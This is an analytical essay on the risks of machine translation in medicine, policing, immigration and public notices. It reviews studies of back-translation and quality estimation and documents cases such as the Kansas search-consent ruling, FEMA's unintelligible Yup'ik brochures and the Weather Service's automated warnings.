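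Back-translation let the doctors use their medical knowledge, because they knew what the instruction was supposed to achieve and could judge whether a patient would understand the English that came back. In the epilepsy instruction, for example, "clonazepam bridge" is shorthand for a short course of one drug while the others take effect. The Chinese translation had turned it into something like "Clonazepam-am-bridge". This suggests back-translation is most useful to people who know the subject well, although Ki and colleagues' participants also benefited without any special knowledge.

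Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two aids. A hospital might, for instance, use quality estimation to sort routine sentences and require a back-translation for anything that mentions a drug. Nobody in either experiment had more than one aid at a time, so it is unclear whether people would use both well. They might ignore a worrying back-translation if a reassuring label appeared above it.

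The doctors mostly wanted a simple verdict on whether the translation was correct, ideally with an explanation of where the errors were. Each doctor also rated how confident they would be using the system they had tried if they had it at work. Those who had seen labels gave the quality-estimation system an average of 2.6 out of 5, and those who had seen back-translations gave Google Translate 1.6. The quality-estimation system was rated higher even though it missed more dangerous errors.

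### Translated discharge instructions since 2023

The translations in that experiment are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers also chose difficult sentences on purpose, so 13 inadequate translations out of 28 does not reflect a normal error rate. They cite the 2019 test by Khoong and colleagues, in which 2% of Google Translate's Spanish sentences and 8% of its Chinese ones could have caused significant harm. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) tested 20 common phrases in seven languages. The share of accurate translations ranged from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian.

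Newer results still depend heavily on the language. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, compared Microsoft's Azure AI Translator with professional translators on 34 real discharge instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital, divided into 148 short sections. Other professional translators scored both versions without knowing which was which.

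| Language | Machine-translated sections with errors that could affect care | Professionally translated sections with such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

In one translation, a child's feeding tube became a "test tube". In another, "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry". A third left out an instruction to take rescue medicine when feeling unwell.

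Twenty of the professionals' 34 Chinese instructions also contained at least one error that could affect care, compared with 30 of the machine's. A human translation can therefore also be unsafe, and a reviewer who compares it with the original may still find errors.

The hospital had chosen a dedicated translation system over a language model, partly because its managers feared that a language model would make things up. That choice may have been a mistake. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate 100 real instructions. Doctors and medical interpreters gave the translations average scores of at least 4.8 out of 5 on every measure. They flagged one translation for its word for "concussion", but decided on review that it was acceptable. However, the study covered only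 Spanish, in which Azure had also done well.

In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) tested three tools, in the versions available in September 2024, on four instructions. Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot each produced potentially harmful translations of two instructions into Albanian and one into Portuguese. ChatGPT-4 produced no potentially harmful translations, and none of the tools produced any in Vietnamese. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, cites a 2025 evaluation by Kong and colleagues, in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate both translated more than 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, ChatGPT-4 translated about 89% accurately and Google Translate about 80%.

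Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested newer models than the other studies did, and found no significant difference in back-translation scores between widely used languages and the two less-resourced ones, Tagalog and Haitian Creole. That is encouraging, but the less-resourced languages did score lower on another automatic measure, which compared the models' translations with professional ones. No bilingual person read the translations, and the researchers acknowledge that their measures may miss an invented dose or the difference between "take" and "do not take". The documents were also polished leaflets on vaccines and cancer, which are easier to translate than a tired doctor's notes.

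All of these tools are now well behind the leading models, so a hospital that uses a current model may have much lower error rates. As error rates fall, a growing share of the warnings from checking aids will be false alarms, which makes the aids harder to use well.

### More confidence without better results

An earlier study found less benefit from back-translation. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) had English speakers write messages, such as a hotel booking, for translation into Czech or Estonian. The researchers tested back-translation, quality estimation and suggested paraphrases of the English. People who saw back-translations became much more confident in their translations, but the translations were no better.

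The results probably differ mainly because the tasks did. In the Spanish and Chinese experiments, people only had to accept or reject a finished translation, so noticing a problem was enough. Zouhar and colleagues measured the quality of the final message, so participants who noticed a problem also had to find English wording that the software would translate better. Someone who reads no Czech has little idea what that wording might be. They may also try to fix an error that arose only when the text was translated back into English. A doctor who rewrote the sentence about losing consciousness to correct its tense would be changing something that was already right in the Chinese, and could make the translation worse.

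If most of the Czech translations were already good enough for a hotel receptionist, people were right to feel more confident when the back-translation matched what they had written. The increase in confidence would be a problem if it was just as large for bad translations as for good ones. In the Spanish experiment, back-translations did falsely reassure people in 16 decisions, leading them to share a bad translation they had meant to hold back.

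The findings also conflict less than they first seem to. Doctors who saw back-translations got better only at catching bad translations and didn't improve overall. Only Ki and colleagues found a clear overall benefit, and they used a language close to English, planted errors in otherwise correct translations, and made half the translations bad. Back-translation seems most useful for deciding whether to stop and find a bilingual person. There is much less evidence that it helps people improve a translation on their own.

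### Asking the recipient

A sender can also find out what the recipient understood. In *OUVIA*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) tested this with spoken requests, such as describing symptoms to a pharmacist, which software translated from English into Portuguese. The 174 senders, who did not speak Portuguese, rated each translation from 1 to 5 for satisfaction, trust and willingness to use it. A Portuguese speaker read the translation and answered up to ten questions about it. A bilingual person then marked the answers and gave the translation an overall score. The senders saw these results and rated the translation again.

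The senders' first ratings were fairly generous for text they couldn't read, averaging between 3.7 and 4.1. After they saw the results, the average fell by about 0.2 for White and Black Americans and by 0.4 for Hindi speakers, whose speech the systems had translated less well.

The senders' final ratings correlated more strongly with the share of correct answers (0.63) than with the bilingual person's overall score (0.56). Correlations with standard automatic quality measures were weaker, between 0.42 and 0.49, but that comparison is unfair because the senders had seen the answers and not the automatic scores. The ratings also reflect what senders thought of a translation, not whether it worked.

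Asking the recipient can catch errors that back-translation hides, if the question is well chosen. If the nurse asks which symptom to watch for, the patient may answer "un taburete negro", which the software will translate as "a black stool". If she asks where the patient would look for it, the answer is more likely to reveal that the patient is thinking of furniture.

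## Immigration and police officers acting on machine translation

In the experiments, the researchers knew which translations were wrong, but in police and immigration work mistakes usually go unnoticed until they have done some harm. The evidence therefore consists of individual cases, some much better documented than others.

### A mistranslated greeting

On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself at a building site in an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. The caption was Arabic for "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him. Haaretz (2017), in *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'*, reported that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. The police discovered their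 mistake when they questioned him, and released him after a few hours.

The officers looked at the photograph as well as the translation. It showed the man standing next to a bulldozer, and because attackers had used bulldozers before, it seemed to confirm the threat. But Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*, describes the man as also smiling and holding a cup of coffee, which fits "good morning" better. The officers seem to have interpreted the photograph in the light of the translation, so it didn't work as a separate check.

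This is probably the clearest example of automation bias in police work. Whoever ordered the arrest may not have been able to read Arabic, but a police force in the West Bank very likely had plenty of people who could. Even if fear of an attack was a reason to act quickly, one of them could have read the short greeting in seconds.

Haaretz wrote that the district police confirmed the details, but according to AFP's *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), police confirmed only that they had mistakenly arrested a man on suspicion of incitement, and would neither confirm nor deny the rest. So the claim that no Arabic speaker saw the post depends on Haaretz. Neither report explains whether the officers trusted the translation or simply didn't think to check it.

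### Refugees' social media posts

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides on refugees' applications, and some of its officers check the refugees' social media posts. In 2019, ProPublica reported that an internal manual for these officers recommended "one of the many free online language translation services" as the most efficient way to read foreign-language posts, and gave step-by-step instructions for Google Translate. The manual acknowledged that these services might occasionally fail on dialect or colloquial writing, and left each officer to decide when to request an expert translation.

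An officer who can't read the post has to make that decision from the translation. ProPublica asked language professors to try the tools on casual tweets, and the results suggest that such decisions would be unreliable. Google translated an Urdu sentence about getting a lot of spankings and a lot of love as "The beating is too big and the love is too windy", which would make most people doubt the translation. A satirical Persian tweet about Iranian officials with relatives in the West read, "Whose child lives in America?" Microsoft's tool translated this as "Who is the American?", which is fluent English and might sound faintly sinister to someone vetting refugees.

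The software could also mistranslate a real threat as something harmless. The officer would then move on without asking for an expert, which would be an omission error.

ProPublica chose tweets that were likely to cause trouble, so its examples don't show how often the tools failed. The manual covered only people joining a spouse or parent who already had refugee status. The US admitted 1,679 of them in 2017, about 3% of all refugees that year. USCIS did not answer when asked whether officers used the same procedure for other refugees or whether the manual was still in force. It had said it would not refuse anyone because of social media alone. ProPublica did not report a refusal caused by a mistranslated post, but advocates told its reporters that refused refugees usually get little explanation, so such a case would be hard to find.

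An officer who followed the manual was not necessarily biased, because they may have distrusted Google Translate and used it only on the agency's instructions. The agency is easier to criticise, because it had evidence that the method was inadequate. A draft review of one pilot programme concluded that automatic translation "was not sufficient". A June 2016 review of another found that two cases with possibly damaging posts needed a native Arabic speaker who knew the region. Recommending the software despite such evidence is very like automation bias. However, the draft review and the manual are both undated, and the people who wrote the manual may not have seen either review.

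### Asylum statements that applicants could not check

Asylum applicants sometimes use translation software themselves. The official then receives a statement in English and may not know that a machine translated it.

The news site Context interviewed Carlos (a pseudonym), a Brazilian man who had fled gangs and spent six months in US immigration detention. He spoke Portuguese and could not read. He completed his asylum form by speaking into a tablet, and an app translated his words. A volunteer translator who later helped him described the sentences on the form as "reversed" and thinks the mistakes explain why his first attempts to get out of detention failed. The authorities released him in May 2020, after she had started working with him.

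Most people who dictate to a tablet can read the screen to check whether it heard them correctly, but Carlos couldn't read the Portuguese either. He might have caught some mistakes if the app had translated the English back into Portuguese and read it aloud. Officials could read the English, and they might have noticed the problem if "reversed" means that the word order was jumbled, but not if it means that a fluent sentence said the opposite of what he meant.

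The account comes from Carlos and his translator, and the link between the mistakes and his detention is her opinion. She may have improved his application in other ways, and immigration authorities were also releasing some detainees that spring because of Covid-19. Carlos had a bad translation and no way to check it, but there is no evidence that anyone trusted the software too much.

In the second case, a US court rejected the asylum claim of a Pashto-speaking woman from Afghanistan because her written statement didn't match her interviews, according to Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023). In the interviews, she had described going through a particular event alone, but the statement seemed to mention other people. Uma Mirkhail, a translator with the volunteer network Respond Crisis Translation, reviewed the documents in 2020 and found that an automated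 tool had changed "I" to "we".

English readers could see the contradiction but not its cause, because "we" reads as naturally as "I" in a sentence. Because of the contradiction, the judge doubted the woman instead of the translation. Some viewers of the Chinese drama similarly explained away a mistranslated subtitle.

Rest of World relied on Mirkhail's account and did not report whether the judge knew that software had translated the statement. If the judge knew, the conflict with the interviews was a good reason to have someone check the Pashto, and failing to do so would count as automation bias. If the judge didn't know, the mistake was to treat an English document as the applicant's own words without asking where it came from.

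Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* mentions another client, who sought asylum because of domestic violence and called her abuser "mi jefe". The phrase literally means "my boss", but some Spanish speakers use it for their father. An AI tool translated it as "my boss" and the authorities denied her application, according to Common Dreams' *ICE's New Immigration Detention Center Guidelines Make Them Even More Dangerous*, an opinion article. Back-translation would probably have hidden this error, because "my boss" translates back to "mi jefe". A human interpreter who didn't know the expression could have made the same mistake. We don't know who used the tool or what else the decision was based on, so we can conclude only that the translation was bad.

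None of this shows how common such errors are. Muhammed Yaseen, an Afghan translator at Respond, told Rest of World that he would expect at least 40% of decisions on Afghan claims to be wrong if people relied on machines, but this is one experienced person's prediction. He is a more reliable source on specific weaknesses, such as the translation of Dari words for some relatives and for military ranks, which can matter a great deal to a former soldier's claim.

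Groups like Respond hear mostly about claims that went wrong, since applicants whose statements were translated well have little reason to call them. This makes errors look more common than they are. But people who lose because of a mistranslation may never find out, which makes errors look rarer than they are. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

### Consent to a search

Court rulings provide much better evidence, because both sides can challenge the witnesses' testimony. In the best-known case, Trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, whose car had a suspended registration, on a Kansas highway in September 2017. Wolting spoke no Spanish and Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English, so Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish on the screen and answered aloud. Eventually Wolting typed "Can I search the car?", or something close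 to it, and took the answer as a yes. He found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

US police can search a car without a warrant if the driver freely agrees. In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas decided that prosecutors had not proved Cruz-Zamora freely agreed, and threw out the drugs as evidence. Google Translate's version of the question was "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" *Buscar* means to look for something, so the officer, Wolting, had apparently asked whether he could look for the car. An interpreter who watched the video counted nine times that Cruz-Zamora said he didn't understand. He had also been confused just before he said yes. Nobody had a record of what Wolting typed or what the screen displayed.

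There was some evidence that Cruz-Zamora did understand. Wolting had pointed to his own eyes and then at the car, and he testified that Cruz-Zamora told him not to steal his money, so Cruz-Zamora presumably knew that the trooper was about to search the car. But Cruz-Zamora may still have taken the request as an order, and he testified that he didn't know he had a choice.

Wolting admitted that he couldn't verify the Spanish, but felt that the answers were "appropriate". That test is sensible for some questions. If a driver answers a question about his journey by saying he's going to Kansas City to see his uncle, he must have understood it. But "yes" is an appropriate answer to almost any yes-or-no question, including a mistranslated one. The Kansas court similarly accepted that an officer might reasonably use the app to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to a search,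 especially when better options existed.

Prosecutors objected that someone who speaks no Spanish can never tell whether a translation is accurate, whether it comes from Google or a live interpreter. Wolting indeed couldn't judge the wording by reading it, but he had seen that the driver was repeatedly confused, and he could have pasted the Spanish back into Google Translate. When someone tried this for the case, it gave "Can I find the car". Wolting agreed that a live interpreter would have been more reliable, although he hadn't known one was available.

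The trooper's decision therefore looks partly like automation bias and partly like the result of having no way to check the translation. His motive may also have played a part, because a trooper who suspects there are drugs in a car wants to hear "yes" and would have some reason to accept it from a poor human interpreter too.

The Kansas court discussed a 2017 Texas ruling in which the judge accepted the evidence even though the officer had also used *buscar*. But that officer had first asked in English, and the driver had responded by opening the trunk.

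Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication* reports that in a 2021 ruling, a Pennsylvania judge found that Google Translate had "an alarming capacity for miscommunication and error" and was not an adequate way to ask for consent to a search. He still refused to suppress a large package of fentanyl as evidence. In a passage of the ruling quoted by Above the Law, he described how the app had changed the trooper's words. According to a transcript, it had turned the trooper's question into a statement about wanting to search, which the judge considered much more coercive than a request.

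In July 2025, a federal appeals court upheld a search in Kentucky that the driver had agreed to by nodding. Trooper Ethan Whitlock had typed his questions into Google Translate and shown the driver the Spanish translation. He testified that Spanish speakers normally understood the app's translations and were obviously confused when they didn't. Judge Griffin (2025), in *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres*, found no sign of confusion and no evidence of a mistranslation.

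Whitlock's experience is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if a driver misread a question and nodded politely, Whitlock would remember it as another success. But the driver in this case answered a series of questions in English, which is good evidence that he understood those questions.

The driver's lawyers had also produced screenshots in which Google Translate turned "search" into the Spanish word for "register". The court treated this as a hypothetical mistranslation. If the word was *registrar*, it may not have been a mistake, because *registrar* is an ordinary Spanish verb for what police do when they search a car. It looks wrong only when someone translates it back into English as "register", so back-translation can evidently cause false alarms in court as well as in hospitals.

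The court in Kansas held the missing record of the Spanish against the government, while the court in Kentucky held the lack of evidence of a mistranslation against the driver. Police could remove much of this uncertainty by using an app that saves every question in both languages. The saved text wouldn't prevent a bad search, but a Spanish speaker could read it later so that a court could find out what the officer had asked.

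### When people are the ones who fail

Human interpreting can fail just as badly. *Speak Anglish* (Benton, 2020), an article on asylum law, recounts the death of Jakelin Caal, a seven-year-old from Guatemala, in US custody in December 2018. Hours earlier, her father had signed a form in English stating that she was in good health. His language was Q'eqchi', but he heard the form in Spanish, which he barely spoke. Nobody offered him a Q'eqchi' interpreter, and he didn't know he could ask for one. His signature, like the "yes" Wolting had, was poor evidence that the person had understood.

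Even a mediocre app might have served that father better, if it had handled Q'eqchi'. It is fair to compare the software with whatever would have happened without it, which may be an expert interpreter, a relative with some English, or nothing. Benton explains that people interviewed at a US asylum office may bring an interpreter but must pay for one themselves, while the immigration courts provide one. Some applicants will use an app because the alternative is to write nothing. The Intercept reported that in 2025 the Department of Homeland Security stopped providing translation for people who call with questions about their employment status or benefits (The Intercept, 2025).

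Errors are hard to correct afterwards, whether a person or a machine made them. Benton notes that an asylum seeker who complains about bad interpreting generally has to show that it affected the outcome of the case. Someone who can't read the English record may not know where to look. *Deportation by Language* (Becker, 2026) uses the term "linguistic refoulement" for forcing people back into danger because of the language they speak. Refoulement is the return of refugees to a place where they are likely to face serious harm. Becker's term covers failures caused by software, an incompetent interpreter or the lack of one.

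### ICE's translation tools since 2025

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests, detains and deports people, had professional language services available. ICE (2025) reported spending $4.5 million on interpreting, translation and transcription in the 2024 financial year. Its contracts gave officers these services in 135 languages, and use of the telephone interpreting line had risen by 13%.

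ICE has since moved towards software. In August 2025, a spokesperson for the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, confirmed to The Intercept that new officers no longer had to take a five-week Spanish course, and said ICE had replaced it with "a more robust translation service for all officers". Five weeks of Spanish wouldn't prepare anyone to interpret an asylum claim, but it might be enough to notice that *buscar* was an odd choice of verb, or that a driver was asking what the officer meant.

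It is unclear what officers received. In November, NBC News' *ICE has not yet purchased translation technology promised for new agents* (2025) cited two department officials who said ICE still hadn't bought the new technology. On 3 December, the Department of Homeland Security (2025) asked companies what iPhone apps they could offer for interpreting and translation, and gave them five days to reply.

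Yet the department's inventory of AI systems, updated in July 2026, lists a real-time translation tool that ICE had been using since June 2025. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the previous version, published in January, had described the tool as not yet deployed. This may not be the tool that was promised, since it is for immigration interviews and the promised one was for officers making arrests.

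The inventory classes the tool as high-impact, meaning its output can be a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Such tools need testing before use, trained staff and a way for people to appeal. Just Security reported that, while the tool was still in development, the department had judged that it did not affect people's rights, seemingly in part because staff would not use it alone for anything vital. The department gave ICE's software for translating emails and phone contents the same status because a human reviews the output, though that review is reassuring only if the reviewer can read the original.

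ICE developed the interview tool with Microsoft Azure. In the Seattle hospital study, Azure's translation software was far less reliable in Somali than in Spanish. ICE may use a different Azure product or a newer version, and the study covered medical instructions rather than interviews. Still, the study is a good reason to ask for separate results for each language.

Rest of World found that three large translation companies with US immigration contracts also advertised machine translation, but each agency chooses whether to use it, so the contracts alone don't show whether officers do. The British company The Big Word lists the UK Ministry of Justice as a client and sells a product that includes machine translation, but the ministry may not use that product. None of this evidence covers officers in the European Union.

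In June 2026, ICE published new standards for the companies and jails that hold its roughly 60,000 detainees. The previous standards required bilingual staff or professional interpreting and translation. Facilities may now use AI translation for "noncritical communication" and informal conversations, Foley (2026) reports in *ICE says relaxed detention standards 'reduce the burden' on contractors*. Examples include exchanging information when a detainee arrives and responding to a written grievance. ICE says detainees will still get free interpreting and translation.

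Using AI for small matters is reasonable, and it could get a detainee who asks for a blanket an answer the same day. But Homer Venters, a specialist in prison health care, told Foley that grievances often contain urgent information, such as a report that a patient has been denied lifesaving treatment. The standards, as Common Dreams quotes them, limit the use of AI to grievances about "basic issues/concerns", but staff who can't read a grievance have to translate it before they can tell whether it is basic.

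Suppose a detainee writes, "No he recibido mi insulina desde el lunes" ("I have not received my insulin since Monday"). If the software drops the "No", the guard reads that the detainee has been receiving insulin since Monday and files the note as routine. The rule would send a serious complaint to a human translator, but the mistranslation makes this one look minor. As with the USCIS manual, the decision to call for help depends on the output that might be wrong. It would be safer for someone who reads the language to look at every grievance, or at least every one that mentions health, medicine or violence in the original. Software could search the original for such words without translating it, although it would miss misspellings and slang.

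## Public notices in languages the issuing agency cannot read

Unlike a trooper talking to a driver, an agency that posts a notice for thousands of people can't watch them read it. If nobody on its staff reads the language either, it relies on people outside the agency to point out mistakes.

### A vaccine page with no Spanish text to approve

In January 2021, the Virginia Department of Health said on its English website that the Covid-19 vaccine "will not be required for Virginians". According to Medscape's *Lost in Translation* (2021), people who used the page's Google Translate menu to read it in Spanish were told that the vaccine wouldn't be necessary. "Required" can mean compulsory or needed, and the software had apparently picked the second meaning. The Spanish translation was fluent and sounded like medical advice.

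A menu like this translates the page when a visitor selects a language, so officials have no finished Spanish document to approve. WRIC's *Translation on Virginia Department of Health's website* reported that the department offered its site in more than 90 languages this way. It's hard to argue that the department trusted the software too much, because it states in its *Language Translation Disclaimer* that it neither controls nor guarantees the quality of the translations.

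The department could have checked the Spanish. Graham's *VDH caught using Google Translate for Spanish version of COVID-19 page again* quotes a state legislator who suggested emailing the department's 5,231 employees to find out who spoke the language. One of them could have read the page in a few minutes. That wouldn't work for all 90 languages, though, and an agency that can't check most of them has to either leave them out or publish text that nobody has read.

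Students at George Mason University noticed the error and told their professor, who alerted the department. WRIC credits a member of the state's vaccination advisory group, who may have been the same professor. The sentence had been online for nearly a month, according to Graham's *Carroll Foy announces proposals for stronger communication with Latinx community*.

At first the department defended the translation. Its spokeswoman said many Spanish speakers would understand that the vaccine wasn't mandatory. "No es necesaria" can mean that, but someone deciding whether to get vaccinated could easily read it as saying the vaccine isn't needed. The replacement text used "obligatoria" (mandatory) and added that the department recommended getting vaccinated.

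Bell notes in *Google Translate Causes Vaccine Mishap* that Latinos in Virginia had received only 9% of doses by mid-January but made up 21% of Covid hospitalisations. The mistranslation probably explains little of that gap, since vaccines were scarce and most people couldn't yet get one. Bell also cites a newspaper's finding that the department's main sources of translation were Google Translate and three marketing agencies that didn't list translation among their services. So even if the department had paid for a translation, the person in charge of it might not have been able to read the language well.

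A month later, a reporter whose first language is Spanish found Google Translate on the state's new vaccine registration site and called the result "workable but not adequate". The reporter's example was "Nombre de pila" for "First name", but that is ordinary Spanish. By April, the department had professional translations of its Covid information.

### Errors with no known machine

In early April 2023, the German embassy to Afghanistan posted a message in Pashto on Twitter condemning the Taliban's ban on women working. Pashto speakers quickly ridiculed it, some claiming that not one sentence was legible, and the embassy later deleted it. Rest of World mentions the post in its article on machine translation but doesn't establish whether software or a person with poor Pashto wrote it, or who approved it.

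The US disaster agency, FEMA, had a larger failure with a human contractor. After Typhoon Merbok hit western Alaska in September 2022, FEMA paid a California company, Accent on Languages, $27,800 to translate information about disaster aid into Yup'ik and Iñupiaq. KYUK, the region's public radio station, reported in *Lost in translation* (2023) that speakers of several Alaska Native languages couldn't understand the results.

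The linguist Gary Holton recognised whole phrases in FEMA's Yup'ik translation from a collection of folklore from the Russian Far East, published in the 1940s. "State News Desk" in the English had become "when she said so, the dog ran farther off from the curtain". Fortune (2023) quotes another line, about a man who will go hunting early and bring nothing. At least one brochure meant to be in Iñupiaq was in the script of Inuktitut, a Canadian language, and Inuktitut speakers couldn't understand it either.

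Translation software doesn't usually fail by copying phrases from a book of folklore. The company's chief executive declined to explain what had happened, so software may have played some part in the Inuktitut brochure, but there is no evidence that it did.

FEMA spokesman Tom Kempton said he had been suspicious from the start. The Iñupiaq text looked "hieroglyphic" to him, but he didn't speak the languages. Iñupiaq uses mostly Latin letters, so comparing the brochure with any Iñupiaq text would have shown that the script was wrong. KYUK doesn't report what he did about his suspicions.

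If no machine was involved, this wasn't automation bias, but the documents still reached the public without a competent reader checking them. FEMA had paid a language company and had some reason to expect usable work. It apparently didn't require anyone who knew Yup'ik or Iñupiaq to read the text before release. About 10,000 people in the Yukon-Kuskokwim Delta learn Yup'ik before English, so finding a Yup'ik reader should have been easy.

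FEMA removed the documents from its website after staff of two members of Congress told it about the problems. It hired an Alaska-based company to continue the work and, according to VICE News, began coordinating with a language centre in the state. The original contractor refunded the money, and in January 2023 FEMA told KYUK that it was no longer working with that company. But the station's *FEMA under civil rights investigation after 'unintelligible' disaster relief application information* (2023) reports that a federal database showed nearly $480,000 in other contracts with the company since September 2022. It was unclear how much of that FEMA had paid.

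FEMA told High Country News that it now uses only Alaska-based companies for Alaska Native languages and requires a second quality review of every translation (*Can AI translate Native languages in times of disaster*).

In October 2025, after the remnants of Typhoon Halong struck the same region, the Minneapolis company Prisma International began looking for Yup'ik and Iñupiaq translators. Prisma advertises a combination of AI and human translation, and its representative told Yup'ik speakers that it was a FEMA contractor. FEMA wouldn't say whether it planned to use Prisma in Alaska. If FEMA did, the second review would probably matter more than whether AI wrote the first draft, as long as the reviewer knew the language and had the English text.

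### Why readers rarely report mistakes

| Notice | How the agency got the text | Who pointed out the problem | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia vaccine page | Google Translate, with no approval of the Spanish | Students, through their professor | After nearly a month |
| German embassy post | Not established | Pashto speakers on Twitter | Quickly |
| FEMA aid documents | A contractor, with no effective check by FEMA | Congressional staff, and later a radio station | Documents still circulating a month after the storm |

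In the Virginia and FEMA cases, the people who got the agency's attention had better access to it than most of the intended readers did. Organised groups had to step in elsewhere too. Medscape reports that Washington, DC, agreed to provide professional translations for its vaccine site after a children's law centre wrote to the mayor. Georgia added Spanish to its vaccine finder after a coalition of Latino advocates complained to the governor.

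Someone who reads only Spanish has little chance of spotting an error like Virginia's, because "the vaccine is not necessary" is a normal sentence. Bilingual readers are best placed to notice it, but they may read only the English page.

Nonsense is easier to recognise, but a reader still has to report it. The contact details may be hard to find in the garbled text, and the person who answers the phone may speak only English. A family whose house has just flooded also has more urgent things to do than report a bad translation. Julia Jimmie, KYUK's translator, said the FEMA documents made her think "someone somewhere thought that nobody spoke or understood our language anymore". A reader who thinks this has little reason to expect a helpful reply.

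A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a translation is good, particularly in a language with few readers. Take some hypothetical figures. If one reader in ten would recognise a certain error, and one in twenty of those would report it, each reader has a 0.5% chance of reporting it. With 1,000 readers, the agency is almost certain to get at least one report, but with 60 readers the chance is only about 26%. Software also tends to translate small languages worst.

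An agency could print a line on every notice, in the reader's language, explaining how to report a mistake. A person would need to translate that line only once. A link to the English original would let a bilingual relative compare the two. The Virginia Department of Health's *Language Access Resource Guide* (2025) gives a route for complaints about language services, through the department's non-discrimination policy, but that seems better suited to someone who was denied an interpreter than to someone who has noticed a wrong word.

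### The chance of an error in a leaflet

Even good translations can produce a risky leaflet, because one critical error is enough. As an illustration, suppose each sentence has a 1% chance of containing a critical error, and errors in different sentences are independent. The chance that all 50 sentences of a leaflet are free of critical errors is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 61%. The chance of at least one is:

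1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

If a reviewer catches and correctly fixes 60% of the errors, each sentence has a 0.4% chance of still containing one:

1 − 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 18%

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Chance of at least one critical error in the leaflet |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| 60% | 18% |
| 90% | 5% |

A 60% catch rate is close to the result of Ki and colleagues' experiment, in which people who saw back-translations recognised 62% of the bad translations. The risk that at least one version contains a critical error also grows with the number of languages. Virginia's guide lists the 12 languages that the department most often needs. If each version of the leaflet independently had an 18% chance of a critical error after review, the chance that all 12 were free of critical errors would be about 9%.

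Real errors aren't independent. If the software mistranslates "boil", it may do so in all five sentences about boiling water. For the same average number of errors, more leaflets then have none, and the flawed ones have several each. A reviewer who misses the mistranslation once may also miss it every time. Errors can cluster across languages too, because an ambiguous English word such as "required" may be mistranslated in many of them.

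The 1% error rate is also an assumption. It could be too high for a strong model translating into Spanish or too low for a weak tool translating into Somali. At 0.1% per sentence, the chance of a critical error in the unreviewed leaflet would be about 5%, the same as with a 1% error rate and a reviewer who catches 90% of errors. Choosing a better tool can therefore help as much as adding an excellent reviewer.

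### Automatic translation of weather warnings

Reader feedback would come too late for many weather warnings, which may be out of date within hours. The US National Weather Service used to translate its forecasts and warnings manually, which it called labour-intensive and unsustainable. NewsNation's *National Weather Service to resume translating its products for non-English speakers* reports that the AI company Lilt took over the translation in late 2023. A translation now takes about a minute, according to the news site MeriTalk.

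Much of the checking happens before a warning is written. Eos' *Weather alert translations on hold until further notice* (2025) describes how forecasters worked with Lilt on software that could translate weather terms accurately. Researchers also test the output with automatic scores. Joseph Trujillo-Falcón of the University of Illinois led a study of the programme with Monica Bozeman of the Weather Service (Yoksoulian, 2026). Trujillo-Falcón's research poster (2026) lists two of the scores, BLEU and chrF++, which both measure how closely a machine translation matches a human one.

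BLEU counts the share of words and short word sequences in the machine translation that also appear in the human version, with a penalty if the translation is too short. The water notice shows its weakness. The correct Spanish has nine words, and the faulty version has the same words in the same order without "No". If we ignore capital letters, every word and sequence in the faulty version matches, so the only deduction is for length:

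BLEU = 100 × e^(1 − 9/8) ≈ 88

That is a very high score for a sentence that tells people to drink contaminated water. Researchers normally average BLEU over many sentences, and the average can still show that one system is generally better than another. But to measure how often the software makes dangerous errors, people would need to read a sample of real warnings in each language and count those errors.

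Testing the software also isn't the same as having a person read each flood warning before it goes out. A bilingual forecaster could quickly check a short warning in Spanish, but few offices are likely to have a Samoan reader on every shift. Unlike Virginia's web page, though, the warnings use a fairly narrow vocabulary that experts can test in advance.

The programme was still incomplete in 2026. *Weather Safety* (2026), from GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that the National Hurricane Center and about a quarter of forecast offices were taking part in December 2025, offering some forecasts and warnings in Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. MeriTalk counts 36 local offices, while Trujillo-Falcón's poster gives 31 offices and up to 12 languages, so the two may be counting different things.

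GAO also found that the Weather Service had not documented measurable performance goals or the resources it needed. The Weather Service's parent agency agreed to produce a new plan. A useful goal would be a maximum rate of critical errors for each language, because an overall rate could look acceptable when results were good in Spanish but poor in Samoan.

Strict checking could also mean fewer warnings in other languages. The Weather Service stopped its automatic translations for part of April 2025 because its contract with Lilt lapsed. GAO found that state and local authorities sent most of their mobile phone alerts only in English between December 2019 and December 2024. About 26 million people in the US have limited English. If an office had to find a human reader for every Samoan warning, it might issue none, which could do more harm than an occasional error.

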